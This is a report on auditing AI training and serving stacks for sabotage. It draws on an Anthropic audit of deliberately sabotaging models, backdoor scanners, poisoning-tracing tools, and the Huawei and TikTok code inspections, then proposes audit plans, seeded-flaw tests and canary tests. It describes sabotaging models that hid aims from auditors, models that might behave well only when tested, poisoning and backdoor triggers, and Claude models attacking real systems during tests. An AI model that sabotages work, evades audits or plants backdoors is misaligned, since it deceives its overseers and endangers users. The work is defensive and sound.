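The audit used Petri, the tool in which an AI auditor simulates situations for the model under test, and produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to harm the company above 97%, and the chance for each harmless model below 50%.

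Someone guessing at random would get all five right about one time in 32, so the result is probably not luck. But five models are too few to estimate a hit rate. On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but these barely affected the average scores because there were thousands of other transcripts, many of which showed less serious misconduct. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An auditor who looks only at averages could therefore miss clear evidence that the software has collected.

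Benchmarks would not have revealed the saboteurs, because the researchers found no significant differences in performance on several capability tests, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

The most important limitation is that nobody had trained these models to hide their behaviour from an audit. They sometimes did things that could not be honest mistakes, and some stated their aim in their private reasoning. They also sabotaged some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. However, the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the comparison harder. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model to be much harder to audit if it does slightly poor work, or if it behaves well whenever it recognises a test. They have not seen their automated auditors investigate slightly poor work effectively.

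Later events give further reason for caution, because they show that a company can have evidence of a problem without reading it. In 2026, Claude models attacked real organisations and systems during cybersecurity tests that had unintended internet access. Anthropic considers this more serious than the similar behaviour it had described in earlier reports on its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi counts 141,006 times that models had this access before anyone noticed. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The models were pursuing the task they had received, so the incidents don't show that the January audit would miss a saboteur.

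### Scanning the weights for a trigger

An audit that simulates ordinary work will usually miss a backdoor if none of the test situations contains the trigger. In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that looks for triggers without prior information about what they are or what they do.

The scanner relies on three tendencies that the researchers found in backdoored models. When the trigger is in the prompt, such a model attends to it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable. The model is also unusually likely to repeat fragments of the data used to train the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. Part of a trigger, or a slightly wrong version, often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

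The scanner first gets the model to repeat text it has memorised. It then picks out phrases that might be triggers, tests how closely the model's response to each one matches these tendencies, and ranks the most suspicious. It doesn't train the model further, which saves compute.

Microsoft tested its scanner on clean and deliberately backdoored versions of open models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Its announcement describes the scanner as effective, with a low false-alarm rate, but gives no figures. The largest model tested has less than half as many weights as the larger Olmo 3 model.

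The scanner needs access to the weights, so a company can use it on its own models, but outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through the company's servers. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same response. A model trained to write insecure code when triggered can do so in many ways, and Microsoft says such triggers are harder to reconstruct, although its early results are promising. A backdoor might also be triggered by a situation, such as working for a particular government, rather than by a phrase, and the announcement doesn't report a test of that kind. A clean scan is therefore useful evidence against simple backdoors, but much weaker evidence against the ones an AI company would have most reason to fear.

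### From a bad answer back to its cause

Once someone has found harmful behaviour, saved checkpoints can help show when the model acquired it. Suppose the 50-day run in the earlier example, with its 1,200 hourly checkpoints, produces a model that writes an unsafe line of code in 1% of its answers to certain prompts. An auditor who halves the range with each test, as Verde does, needs only eleven tests to find the hour when the behaviour began. With 500 of those prompts per test, the chance of missing the behaviour at a checkpoint that has it is below 1%.

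The auditor can then look up which code, settings and data the run was using in that hour. Running programs often keep using the code they started with, so the responsible change may have been made at or before the last restart. If the behaviour first appears when reinforcement learning begins, the reward code is an obvious place to start. If the behaviour was already present when that stage began, the auditor should look at the earlier stages.

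This search assumes that the behaviour stays once it appears. Many behaviours develop gradually or come and go, and for those the auditor has to test more checkpoints and plot how often the behaviour occurs. To test old checkpoints for a backdoor, the auditor also needs to know the trigger or have a few candidates, which a scanner like Microsoft's might supply.

After finding the responsible change, a company still has to work out which models it affected. Anthropic's reward-code error affected at least three. Redwood Research says that if a developer uses affected models to teach later ones how to write out their reasoning, the later models could inherit part of the problem. A company therefore needs a record of which models helped to train which others.

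The cause may also be in the training data. CodeTracer, a tool from the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas, starts with an insecure piece of code that a model has written and looks for the training examples that taught the model to write it. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* describes three steps:

1. A language model summarises what makes the code unsafe, ignoring details such as variable names.
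2. A search program finds the 500 training files whose logic is most similar.
3. The language model checks each of those files for the same unsafe pattern.

The researchers hid a small number of poisoned files among more than a million ordinary Python files from GitHub. CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned ones. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost about 33 cents. When the researchers removed the files it identified, the attack almost always failed. CodeTracer remained accurate with eight million ordinary files, and missed only a few percent when the poisoned files contained filler code or comments written to mislead it.

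Help Net Security warns that the three unsafe patterns in the main test are also common in innocent code, so CodeTracer's false-alarm rate is informative only if the ordinary files included enough innocent examples of those patterns.

CodeTracer also can't help until someone has recognised a bad answer for it to trace. It can identify a poisoned file but not who is responsible for it being in the training data. For that, investigators need records of where the file came from and which change to the data-processing code let it through. If the fault was in the reward code or in how the software averaged the loss, every training example may be harmless, so CodeTracer would have no poisoned file to find.

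## What happened when auditors had to clear a whole codebase?

Auditors who have to clear a whole codebase start with only the code and a suspicion about its supplier, without a bad answer to trace. Britain took on this task in 2010 with equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. The United States later negotiated an inspection of TikTok, whose AI recommender chooses the videos each user sees. In both cases, officials worried about what the Chinese government could make the company do. Neither effort is known to have found a planted flaw, and neither could rule one out.

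### Thirty-eight people in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but the British government vetted its staff and decided which products were relevant to national security. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, did most of this work. From 2014, an Oversight Board reported on the centre every year. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry.

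The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). Everyone needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, which typically took six months, and new recruits worked under escort during that time. One failed the vetting and had to leave. Few people had both the skills and the background to qualify, so staff who resigned were hard to replace. The Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that six people left in 2019 and that staffing fell to 34 before recovering to 39.

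Huawei approved the centre's new building to hold all of Huawei's source code, and the centre built test networks there that resembled those of British operators. Huawei had 30 days to answer a request for source code and 12 weeks to supply hardware. In 2019 it was late with three of 27 software requests and five of 30 hardware requests, and one of these delays held up a review.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and found no major concerns. It found that in 2019 Huawei had received three reports on minor issues before the NCSC or the operators did. The firm did not assess the quality of the technical work, so its approval does not show how many flaws the centre caught.

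Analysts examined products either individually or in the combinations that an operator used. They completed 39 single-product evaluations in 2018 and 42 in 2019, enough to meet the NCSC's target of examining every relevant product at least once every two years. The operators, the NCSC and the centre agreed on the order of evaluations, based on risk. Because the products were large and complex, the analysts relied on software tools to scan all the code.

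Huawei's way of releasing software gave the auditors more to review. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. Huawei said all five belonged to a global product line, but the Oversight Board had no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on reviews done in other countries.

The centre normally reported each finding to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details until Britain had protected its networks, as it did in 2019. An AI company that suspects one of its own engineers would need a similar exception, because reviewers usually report a flaw straight to the person who wrote the code.

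### Matching the equipment to the source

Reading the source code could reassure operators only if the programs in their equipment had been built from it. The centre first tried to confirm this in 2011 but couldn't, because Huawei's delivery team had been sending it only the part of the code that covered the features British operators had bought. The centre worked from this incomplete copy for roughly its first six years. In December 2016 Huawei agreed to provide all the code, and it appears to have done so since 2017.

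The test was somewhat looser than a reproducible build, since the rebuilt program could differ from Huawei's if the auditors could explain the differences. Even so, only one product had passed by early 2018. No British operator could install the version that passed, because it needed other software versions that their networks did not have.

The NCSC then asked the centre to find out why matching was so hard. The Oversight Board lists what it found in Huawei's build process:

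- Virtual machines (simulated computers used for the build) were supposed to start clean but contained source files from earlier builds.
- Some compilers gave different results from the same source, or changed how they optimised it according to a setting on the machine.
- Components with the same version number had significantly different contents.
- Some components went back to an older version when the product moved to a newer one.

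The centre had described many of these problems in a 2016 report, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time.

In a well-run build, a mismatch between a program and its source code is a warning, as it could have been at SolarWinds. Mismatches were normal at Huawei, so the auditors would have learned very little from finding another. The centre and the NCSC eventually agreed that it would be better for Huawei to redesign its build process than for the centre to keep trying to match its output.

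Matching improved. By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight product builds, and Huawei had promised to make matching possible for all officially released network products sold in Britain from December 2020. But Huawei was still doing this work as a special project for Britain, whereas the NCSC had wanted matching to be a routine result of every build. The NCSC doubted that the improvement would last.

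### Hundreds of flaws and no finding of sabotage

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the increase to the centre's growing skill and to some badly written components, and did not think Huawei's code had become worse. Many of the flaws were elementary, such as default passwords and code that an attacker could crash or take over by sending an oversized message.

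One study compared two versions of Huawei's software for a 4G base station to see whether the company's improvements were working. The older version had 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from four different releases, as well as 304 partial copies. The newer version had six complete copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. With so many copies, a programmer could fix a flaw in one and leave it in others.

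The study also checked whether programmers followed Huawei's own rules against using functions that copy data without checking that it fits. On one circuit board that handled outside traffic, the program called safe copying functions more than 5,000 times and unsafe ones more than 600 times. In some places, the source code redefined the name of a safe function to run the unsafe version. Anyone reading the rest of the code would have seen the approved name and assumed the check was there. The Oversight Board concluded that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it."

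This removed a protection, was concealed, and was apparently deliberate, but the likely motive was ordinary. A developer who had to satisfy a new rule and had no time to rewrite old code might do this to pass an internal check. An auditor who attributed every disguised flaw to a foreign state would have wrongly accused many developers who were short of time.

A repair in 2019 looked even worse. The centre had found critical flaws in equipment that connects customers to the fixed network, and British operators had to take emergency measures. Huawei delivered a patch on time, but it added a command that switched off the product's backup defences. If an insider at an AI company had submitted an urgent security fix that did this, investigators would probably have looked at that person first. The NCSC instead saw "a complete lack of security awareness" and blamed Huawei's poor repair process.

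In both the 2019 and 2020 reports, the NCSC said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It described them as basic engineering failures that many kinds of attacker could exploit. This judgement covered only the flaws the centre had found. It also did not mean that the equipment was safe from China, which could exploit an accidental flaw it learned of as easily as a planted one.

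### What "limited assurance" meant

The Oversight Board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks from Huawei's equipment. The centre could not show that it had read the code that was running, and the NCSC had seen no credible plan to correct the underlying problems. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering, but the NCSC considered this a budget for activities not yet specified.

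Even limited assurance depended on the centre's knowledge of the equipment already in use. In an emergency, the NCSC could use that knowledge to tell Huawei how to repair a particular product. It expected new products to be harder to manage because the centre would know less about them. The expertise gained through inspection was therefore specific to particular products, and it went out of date as Huawei replaced them.

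Huawei had made real progress by 2021. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) says that Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020. Of the circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system, Huawei and the operators updated or replaced 17% by the end of 2019 and another 35% during 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% to deal with.

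The same report found "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and security during 2020. Huawei had got better at fixing the flaws the centre pointed out, but the centre kept finding new ones of the same kinds. Counting repairs would have made Huawei look much better than counting the flaws in new code.

The change that most affected Huawei's future in Britain came from outside the laboratory, when the United States tightened its export rules in May 2020. The NCSC then advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared the rules would prevent it and the centre from providing sufficient assurance. Huawei had already begun replacing American components, and the centre expected the redesigned products to take more effort to analyse. In July 2020 the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's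 5G networks by 2027.

### An inspection plan for TikTok

The American dispute over TikTok was about user data as well as code. Officials feared that China could make ByteDance hand over information about Americans or secretly change what they saw on the app. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its interests in TikTok's American operations, and two years of negotiations followed.

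ByteDance's side made what it called its final offer on 23 August 2022. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024) reproduces a sworn declaration by David Newman, a senior official at the Department of Justice, who describes the offer and why the government rejected it. The inspection would have worked as follows:

1. The software company Oracle would store all the source code for the American platform on its own servers in the United States.
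2. Oracle and a separate source code inspector could examine that code.
3. ByteDance would send later changes to centres run by Oracle, and no change would reach the American platform until Oracle had reviewed it.
4. The government could order Oracle to stop downloads and updates of the app, a power that TikTok called the "kill switch".

Oracle would also have reported regularly to the government, and other outside auditors would have monitored compliance. On paper, this was stricter than the arrangement in Banbury, where the centre often examined products already in British networks.

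The government had several objections unrelated to reading code. Some American data could still have gone to China, and ByteDance's executives would have kept some control over the American business. Newman also wrote that the government lacked the resources to verify that ByteDance was complying.

His objection to source review would have applied even if Oracle had checked every line. TikTok has a feature called "heating", which lets employees promote a video by hand. An auditor can confirm that the feature works as designed, but the code doesn't show which videos an employee will promote next month, or on whose instructions. To detect misuse, someone has to record each promotion and check that there was a legitimate reason for it. An AI company's system prompts and launch settings need the same records and checks.

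### How long two billion lines would take to read

The size of the codebase was the other difficulty. In a letter to TikTok's American operator, Senator Edward Markey (2026) cites two estimates from Newman's declaration, one that TikTok's algorithms amount to two billion lines of code and one by Oracle that reviewing the source code would take three years. Two billion lines would be about 46 times the size of the Linux kernel, but Markey does not say how the lines were counted.

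To finish in three years, Oracle would have had to review about 1.8 million lines a day, including weekends. At an assumed 300 lines an hour and 1,800 hours a year, one careful reviewer would need about 6.7 million hours, or 3,700 years, to read the code once. Finishing in three years would require more than 1,200 full-time reviewers. The 38 people at HCSEC would have needed about 97 years, working on it full-time. Oracle must therefore have expected software to do most of the review.

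The code would also keep changing. If ByteDance altered only 1% of it each month, reviewers would have 20 million changed lines to read in addition to the original code. Reading the changes would take about 67,000 hours a month, which is full-time work for around 440 people.

Auditors can shrink the task by first using tools to set aside duplicate files, automatically generated code and outside packages that exactly match their public releases. They can then concentrate on the parts that affect what users see, and use software to select which of those lines a person should read. The percentages in this example are assumptions chosen only to show how the savings multiply.

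| Stage | Lines left | Years of one reviewer's work |
|---|---|---|
| Whole codebase | 2 billion | 3,700 |
| After tools set aside 60% as copies, generated code or known packages | 800 million | 1,480 |
| After auditors keep the riskiest 10% of the rest | 80 million | 148 |
| After tools select 10% of that for people to read | 8 million | 15 |

Five people could read the remaining 8 million lines in three years. But each stage could miss the sabotage. If the sabotaged code has a 90% chance of surviving the first two cuts, the tools have a 60% chance of selecting it, and a reviewer has a 50% chance of recognising it, the audit has a 27% chance of catching it (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5). Having the same reviewers read everything would raise that to 50%. The shortcuts would reduce the work by 99.6% and the chance of detection by a little under half, which most organisations would consider worthwhile.

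The first cut can remove code that still needs auditing. Huawei's code contained OpenSSL files that its programmers had modified, and components that shared a version number but had different contents. A tool that recognised packages by name or version would have dismissed all of these as known. The tool used for this cut has to compare the files themselves, for example by their hashes, and keep anything that differs.

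Language models reduce the work of a full review more than any of these steps. Datadog's figure for a first look at about 5,000 tokens is 1.6 cents. Assuming ten tokens to a line, that covers about 500 lines, so one pass over four million pieces of that size would cost $64,000. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce 40,000 false alarms, which people could check in under four reviewer-years at ten minutes each.

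Oracle made its three-year estimate before such tools were widely available, so the figure may no longer be right. Reading is also the part of the audit that models speed up. But a model that sees 500 lines at a time can miss a flaw spread over several files, and Newman's objection about features like heating would still apply even if the model could see the whole codebase.

### What the court decided

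In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok challenged the law, and the D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge on 6 December.

TikTok called the government's concerns about data speculative. It disputed details of the government's claims about what it collected and pointed to protections it had already introduced, such as storing sensitive data in the United States. Evidence submitted on its side described its recommendation engine as customised for different markets and "subject to special vetting in the United States." But its own witnesses argued that the American app was too closely integrated with the global platform to be sold separately, which the court thought supported the government's case.

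The judges did not doubt that the proposed agreement would have reduced the risk somewhat. They upheld the law partly because the government was not confident that it had "sufficient visibility and resources to monitor" TikTok's promises, and did not trust the company to keep them. The court said it could "neither fault nor second guess" the government on these points. It relied on an earlier case about Chinese-controlled phone companies, in which officials had said they could not reliably detect secret, state-backed evasion.

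The government had predicted that ByteDance would try to comply if China asked it to manipulate content on the American platform, and reported that ByteDance had acted on Chinese demands to censor content outside China. The court ruled that the government could act on informed judgement without waiting for the harm to happen, so the ruling didn't settle whether experts could find a manipulated recommender by reading its code. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

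The uncertainty counted against the supplier. While an employee accused of sabotage can reasonably demand evidence against them personally, a supplier of critical software may lose its market because nobody can verify its good conduct, even if nobody has shown any misconduct.

### The joint venture of 2026

In January 2026 ByteDance moved TikTok's American operations into a joint venture, TikTok USDS, owned mainly by American investors. The venture licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance, then retrains and reviews it, according to Quartz (2026). The global business, which ByteDance still controls, kept responsibility for e-commerce, advertising and marketing on the American app. In a statement quoted by the broadcaster KVIA, the venture promised "defined safeguards", including algorithm security and software assurances.

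The 2024 law required a sale that ended any cooperation with ByteDance over the algorithm. President Trump determined that the deal qualified. Markey, who had opposed the law as rushed, argues that the licence is exactly the kind of continuing relationship Congress wanted to end. Whatever its legal status, the arrangement depends on reviewing the source code, and the Department of Justice had told the court that such a review could not rule out malicious use. But the company that runs the American app now has mainly American owners, who have a reason to want the review to succeed.

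Retraining could remove some kinds of sabotage. If the venture trains a new model from scratch, any hidden preference in ByteDance's weights disappears, but some of it may remain if the venture only adjusts those weights. Neither approach corrects the training code, which could still reward the model for the wrong thing. The code around the model also affects what users see. Markey asks about software that selects possible videos, filters out ineligible ones, ranks the rest and assembles the feed, and a video removed by an early filter will never reach the retrained model.

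Training on American data could still teach the new model any bias the old system had, even if the data is honest. Users can only watch or skip videos that the old system showed them, so if it rarely showed videos on some subject, the records would contain few signs that anyone liked them. The venture could test for this by showing a small share of users randomly selected videos and comparing their reactions with the model's predictions.

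Markey wrote to the venture on 29 May 2026 to ask whether the first source review was finished, how long each update took to review, which models the venture would retrain, and whether ByteDance would still design or train any of them. He requested written answers by 18 June. He also wrote that ByteDance could send a malicious change labelled as an urgent security fix, and the venture would then have to choose between leaving users exposed and releasing code it had not properly read. This is plausible, because Huawei's 2019 patch was an urgent repair that also weakened the product.

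In a separate letter to Oracle, Markey (2026) asked whether its employees would read the code themselves or only check that the venture had done so. He wrote that Oracle had refused his staff's repeated requests for briefings. Oracle is also one of the venture's three managing investors, according to a Reuters report cited by the business news site PYMNTS, so it has a financial interest in the result. Huawei's ownership of HCSEC created a more obvious conflict of interest, but the public could read an annual report and the results of an outside audit of the centre's independence.

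### Why bad code gives a saboteur cover

The Huawei audit established far more than anything the public has seen about TikTok's code.

| | Huawei in Britain | TikTok in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 38 or 39 vetted specialists | Oracle, under the 2022 plan; the joint venture with Oracle's help since 2026 |
| Match between source and running program | Verified for eight builds by the end of 2019 | No public result |
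| Flaws found | Hundreds a year, with detailed examples | No public result |
| Official view of the assurance available | Limited | Insufficient, in the government's view in 2024 |
| Evidence of state sabotage | The NCSC did not believe the known defects came from it | The government predicted compliance with Chinese requests |

The British reviewers had real access, good tools and ten years, and they made the networks safer, but they couldn't distinguish a planted flaw from the ordinary ones around it. Suppose an audit finds 400 flaws, one of them planted, and tracing each flaw's origin takes a week. One investigator would need about eight years to check them all. In a cleaner codebase with nine accidental flaws and one planted, the same work would take ten weeks.

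Poor records make each of those investigations harder. The NCSC expected Huawei to be able to trace every program back to its source code and to the people who wrote it. Without such records, an investigator can't look up who made a suspicious change, and has little chance of establishing intent. The author of a planted flaw could also point to hundreds of similar mistakes by colleagues.

An AI company auditing its own training stack starts from a better position than either government, because it controls the build machines and can question its engineers. But research code tends to accumulate the same problems, with copied files, abandoned experiments and settings nobody remembers choosing. Before paying people to read such a codebase, the company should remove the duplicates, rebuild the programs on clean machines and make sure each change has an identifiable author. This work would be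 worthwhile even if nobody had sabotaged anything, so it is easier to justify than a search that may find nothing.

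## Where should an audit with limited time look, and how can its power be measured?

Even in a tidy codebase with good records, an audit team can usually read only a small part of what has changed. Suppose an AI company merged 10,000 changes to its training and serving stacks in the past year, and gives three people four weeks (about 420 working hours) to look for sabotage. If a close reading takes half an hour, they can read 500 changes (5% of the total) in 250 hours, which leaves 170 hours for everything else. They need a way to choose the 500 and, afterwards, to estimate how much sabotage their search was likely to catch.

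### An audit plan in seven steps

1. Decide which models, dates and systems the audit covers, and who might be responsible. If the suspect is an engineer, the team starts with the changes that person wrote or approved. For an AI agent, it also needs the changes recorded under the names of people who used the agent. For an executive, it starts with exceptions and emergency overrides, and for an outside intruder, with dependencies, builds and unusual logins.
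2. Freeze a copy of the code and its history, along with dependencies, build recipes, launch settings, system prompts and access logs, and record a hash of each. Someone the suspect doesn't manage should keep the hashes. Engineers can go on working in the live codebase, but any later edit to the evidence will show up as a mismatch.
3. Rank the components by how much harm one change could do and how likely the company's other checks are to miss it.
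4. Find out who wrote, approved and deployed each change to the top-ranked components. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging who approved a new model for release, how the company tested it and how it was meant to behave. With such a log, the team can compare a change with what the company intended at the time.
5. Read the riskiest changes closely, together with the code around them.
6. Repeat key calculations with independent code. For example, someone who has never seen the company's scoring program writes a new one from the rules of the test, and both programs score the same saved answers. The team then looks into every answer on which they disagree.
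7. Record what the audit left out, including components nobody opened, logs that were missing and suspicions nobody resolved.

The last step is easy to neglect. After Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for unintended internet access, the Office of Representative Casar complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered. It also asked whether Anthropic could now say that the three incidents it had found were the only ones. Outsiders cannot judge the answer without knowing what the review covered.

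### Four components to read first

An audit team with limited time should spend most of it reading data filters, reward code, evaluation code and deployment settings. These make up a small part of the code, and one change to any of them can have a large effect.

Data filters are a good place to look, partly because a slightly weaker filter can make poisoning much easier. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents, about 287,000 tokens, were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. They then consider a much larger model trained on 100 trillion tokens. To get 287,000 poisoned tokens past its filter, an attacker would have to supply about 287 million if the filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, but only about 29 million if it removes 99%. A drop of less than one percentage point therefore cuts the amount needed by nine-tenths. The calculation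 assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for the larger model, which the research did not test. Banerjee and Aarne add that an attacker could corrupt the data used to train the filter, so an audit of the filter should include that data.

Reward code matters because its effects remain in the weights after someone corrects the code. The company would notice many faults in the other components through its evaluation code. Deployment settings can affect every user within minutes. The Next Web reported that a single setting left Anthropic's biological-weapons filters off for contractors for eleven months. Bad settings are easier to reverse than bad training, so a company that mainly fears lasting damage might rank deployment settings fourth.

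| Component | What one bad change could do | Why other checks might miss it | A quick test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filters | Let poisoned text into every model trained on the data | Nobody can read the data | Compare what the old and new versions remove |
| Reward code | Teach the model something harmful | Training finishes normally and rewards look good | Score answers already known to be right or wrong |
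| Evaluation code | Hide other faults and influence which checkpoint survives | The company relies on it to find faults | Score an old checkpoint again |
| Deployment settings | Change every answer or turn off a safeguard | Edits are short and may get little review | Compare the settings in use with the approved ones |
| Numerical libraries | Corrupt calculations throughout training | The code is too large to read | Compare results with a slower, trusted routine |
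| Billing and account pages | Expose customers' data, with little effect on the model | Ordinary security audits already cover them | None needed for this audit |

Numerical libraries rank lower because they take so long to read, although a fault in one could do as much damage as bad reward code. It makes sense to test them and read other code instead.

### Random samples and chosen ones

If one of the 10,000 changes is malicious and the team reads 500 at random, it has a 5% chance of reading the malicious one. Suppose instead that there is a 70% chance that the malicious change is among the 400 changes the team ranks as riskiest. If the team reads those 400 and a random 100 of the other 9,600, its chance of reading the malicious change is 70.3%.

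The random 100 add only 0.3 percentage points, but they test the ranking. If five of them affect reward code in a way the team hadn't considered, about 480 of the 9,600 changes ranked as low-risk probably do, and the team should revise its ranking. Random selection also keeps an insider who knows the ranking from being certain that a change outside the top 400 will go unread.

Random sampling does better when the sabotage involves many changes. With ten malicious changes among the 10,000, a random 500 would include at least one of them about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Of the two methods, only random sampling also gives a fair estimate of how common ordinary mistakes are across the codebase, because a list of the riskiest changes will probably contain more than its share of mistakes.

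### Checking changes as they arrive or auditing what has built up

Reviewing each change when it arrives can stop sabotage before it affects a model. The author still remembers why they made the change, and the reviewer has only a few lines to read. But the reviewer sees one change at a time, and some flaws, like Hugging Face's averaging error, arise only from how several pieces of code interact.

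An audit of the accumulated code can find such combinations, as well as flaws that entered before the company required reviews. But it may come too late, because a model could have trained with the flawed code for months. The auditors also have to read reverted changes, because a model may have trained while those changes were in place.

A company can do both for its most sensitive components. If its reward code had 20,000 lines, one person reading 300 lines an hour would need about 67 hours to read it all. Two people could split the reading and finish within a week before each major training run. Reading the whole stack that often would be impossible, so for most other code the company has to rely on reviewing it when it arrives and sampling it occasionally.

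### Using seeded flaws to measure an audit

Finding no sabotage in an audit means little unless someone knows how often the same audit would have found sabotage that was there. To estimate this, someone outside the audit team writes, with the company's permission, say, 20 harmful changes of the kinds the company fears and adds them to the frozen copy. The auditors know that the copy contains these seeded flaws, but not how many or where.

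The seeds should never enter the live codebase, where a forgotten one could reach a training run. Before the audit starts, the organiser should write down a full list of the seeds and give its hash to a third person. This stops the organiser from quietly dropping seeds the auditors missed, and stops a real saboteur from claiming their own change was a seed.

If the auditors find 12 of the 20 seeded flaws, their hit rate is about 60% for flaws of that kind. With only 20 seeds this estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 78%. Finding 60 of 100 would narrow the interval to between 50% and 69%, but someone would have to write 80 more convincing flaws.

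The average can also hide large differences. The 12 might consist of nine out of ten crude flaws and three out of ten subtle ones, and a company worried about a skilled insider should care mostly about the result for subtle flaws. It helps to report the results for each group separately, along with the number of innocent changes the auditors flagged.

Seeded flaws can also give a rough estimate of how many accidental flaws remain. If auditors who caught 60% of the seeded flaws also found 30 that nobody seeded, there were probably about 50 accidental flaws, of which about 20 are still in the code.

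### What a clean result does to the probability of sabotage

Suppose there is a 1% chance, before the audit, that the codebase contains one malicious change. Out of 10,000 companies in this position, 100 would have been sabotaged. If each company's auditors read every change and had a 60% chance of spotting a malicious one, they would catch the sabotage at 60 companies and miss it at 40. The other 9,900 would also get a clean result, provided that investigators cleared up all the false alarms. Of the 9,940 clean results, 40 (0.4%) would be wrong. A clean full audit therefore lowers the probability of sabotage from 1% to about 0.4%.

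If each team instead read a random 5% of changes, it would have a 3% chance of catching the malicious one (0.05 × 0.6). Of the 100 sabotaged companies, 97 would get a clean result, so the probability would fall only to 97 ÷ 9,997, or about 0.97%. In general, if *p* is the probability of sabotage before the audit and *d* is the chance that the audit detects existing sabotage, the probability after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

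| Audit with a clean result | Probability beforehand | Chance of detection | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 500 of 10,000 changes | 1% | 3% | 0.97% |
| Riskiest 400 and a random 100 | 1% | 42% | 0.58% |
| All changes | 1% | 60% | 0.40% |
| All changes, if real sabotage is as hard to find as the subtle seeds | 1% | 30% | 0.70% |
| All changes, with stronger suspicion at the start | 10% | 60% | 4.3% |

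The second row shows that a team with limited time can get about 70% of the reduction from reading every change by reading only 5% of them, as long as the ranking is as good as assumed. Getting the probability down to 0.1% would take an audit with a 90% chance of detection, far better than most of the human reviewers managed in earlier experiments.

All these figures assume that real sabotage resembles the seeds. Real sabotage may well be harder to find, because a colleague who writes 20 flaws in a few days will probably not hide them as well as someone with months to prepare one. The auditors may also read more carefully than usual because they know the copy contains seeds. Both effects would make the measured hit rate too high, so 0.4% is better treated as the best case.

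The starting figure is also a judgement, because there are too few public cases to calculate it from. The table is still useful because people who disagree about the starting figure can agree on how far the audit should move it.

### Canary tests for data filters

Seeded flaws measure how well people and tools review code. Banerjee and Aarne propose canary testing, a related test for data filters. The company plants samples it knows are malicious and that a sound filter should catch. If they get through, someone may have tampered with the filter.

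The more canaries a test uses, the smaller the change it can detect. Suppose a filter normally catches 99.9% of them and someone reduces this to 99%, which cut the attacker's work by nine-tenths in the earlier example. With 100 canaries, the weakened filter misses at least one 63% of the time, but the intact filter also does so about 10% of the time. With 1,000, the intact filter misses about one on average and the weakened filter about ten. An alarm triggered by five or more misses would detect the weakened filter about 97% of the time and would rarely go off by mistake.

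The test can't detect a change to the filter that lets through only a kind of poison missing from the canaries. It also doesn't help with attacks that a working filter already misses. Banerjee and Aarne describe one such attack, called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model given an exact description of the attack still failed to pick out the poisoned samples. People who can edit the filter should not be able to see the list of canaries, since they could make it catch only the canaries. The company also has to remove every canary before training starts.

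### Red-team exercises led by the government

Seeds and canaries are fixed once planted, but people playing the attacker in a red-team exercise can change their approach when a defence stops them. Banerjee and Aarne want the American government to fund regular red-team exercises at AI companies. They cite Eligible Receiver as a precedent, a classified exercise in 1997 in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The defences proved inadequate, and the findings contributed to the creation of what later became US Cyber Command.

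Banerjee and Aarne would split the work because few people are good at both breaking into systems and corrupting models. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into data stores, computing clusters and development systems. Private security firms such as Trail of Bits would start with access and try to corrupt a model. The firms would work on isolated clusters with replicas of the training software, since an attack on a real run could ruin it and waste millions of dollars of computing. Banerjee and Aarne are not sure this would be realistic enough.

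In the early rounds, the attackers would have full access, plenty of time and knowledge of the defences. Later rounds would remove these advantages one at a time, which would show the minimum defences a company needs to detect and block an attack. A pilot would involve one or two volunteer companies, and two or three more would join in the second year. From the third year, the government could require participation from developers with large federal contracts. The results would be classified, but companies would share anonymised lessons.

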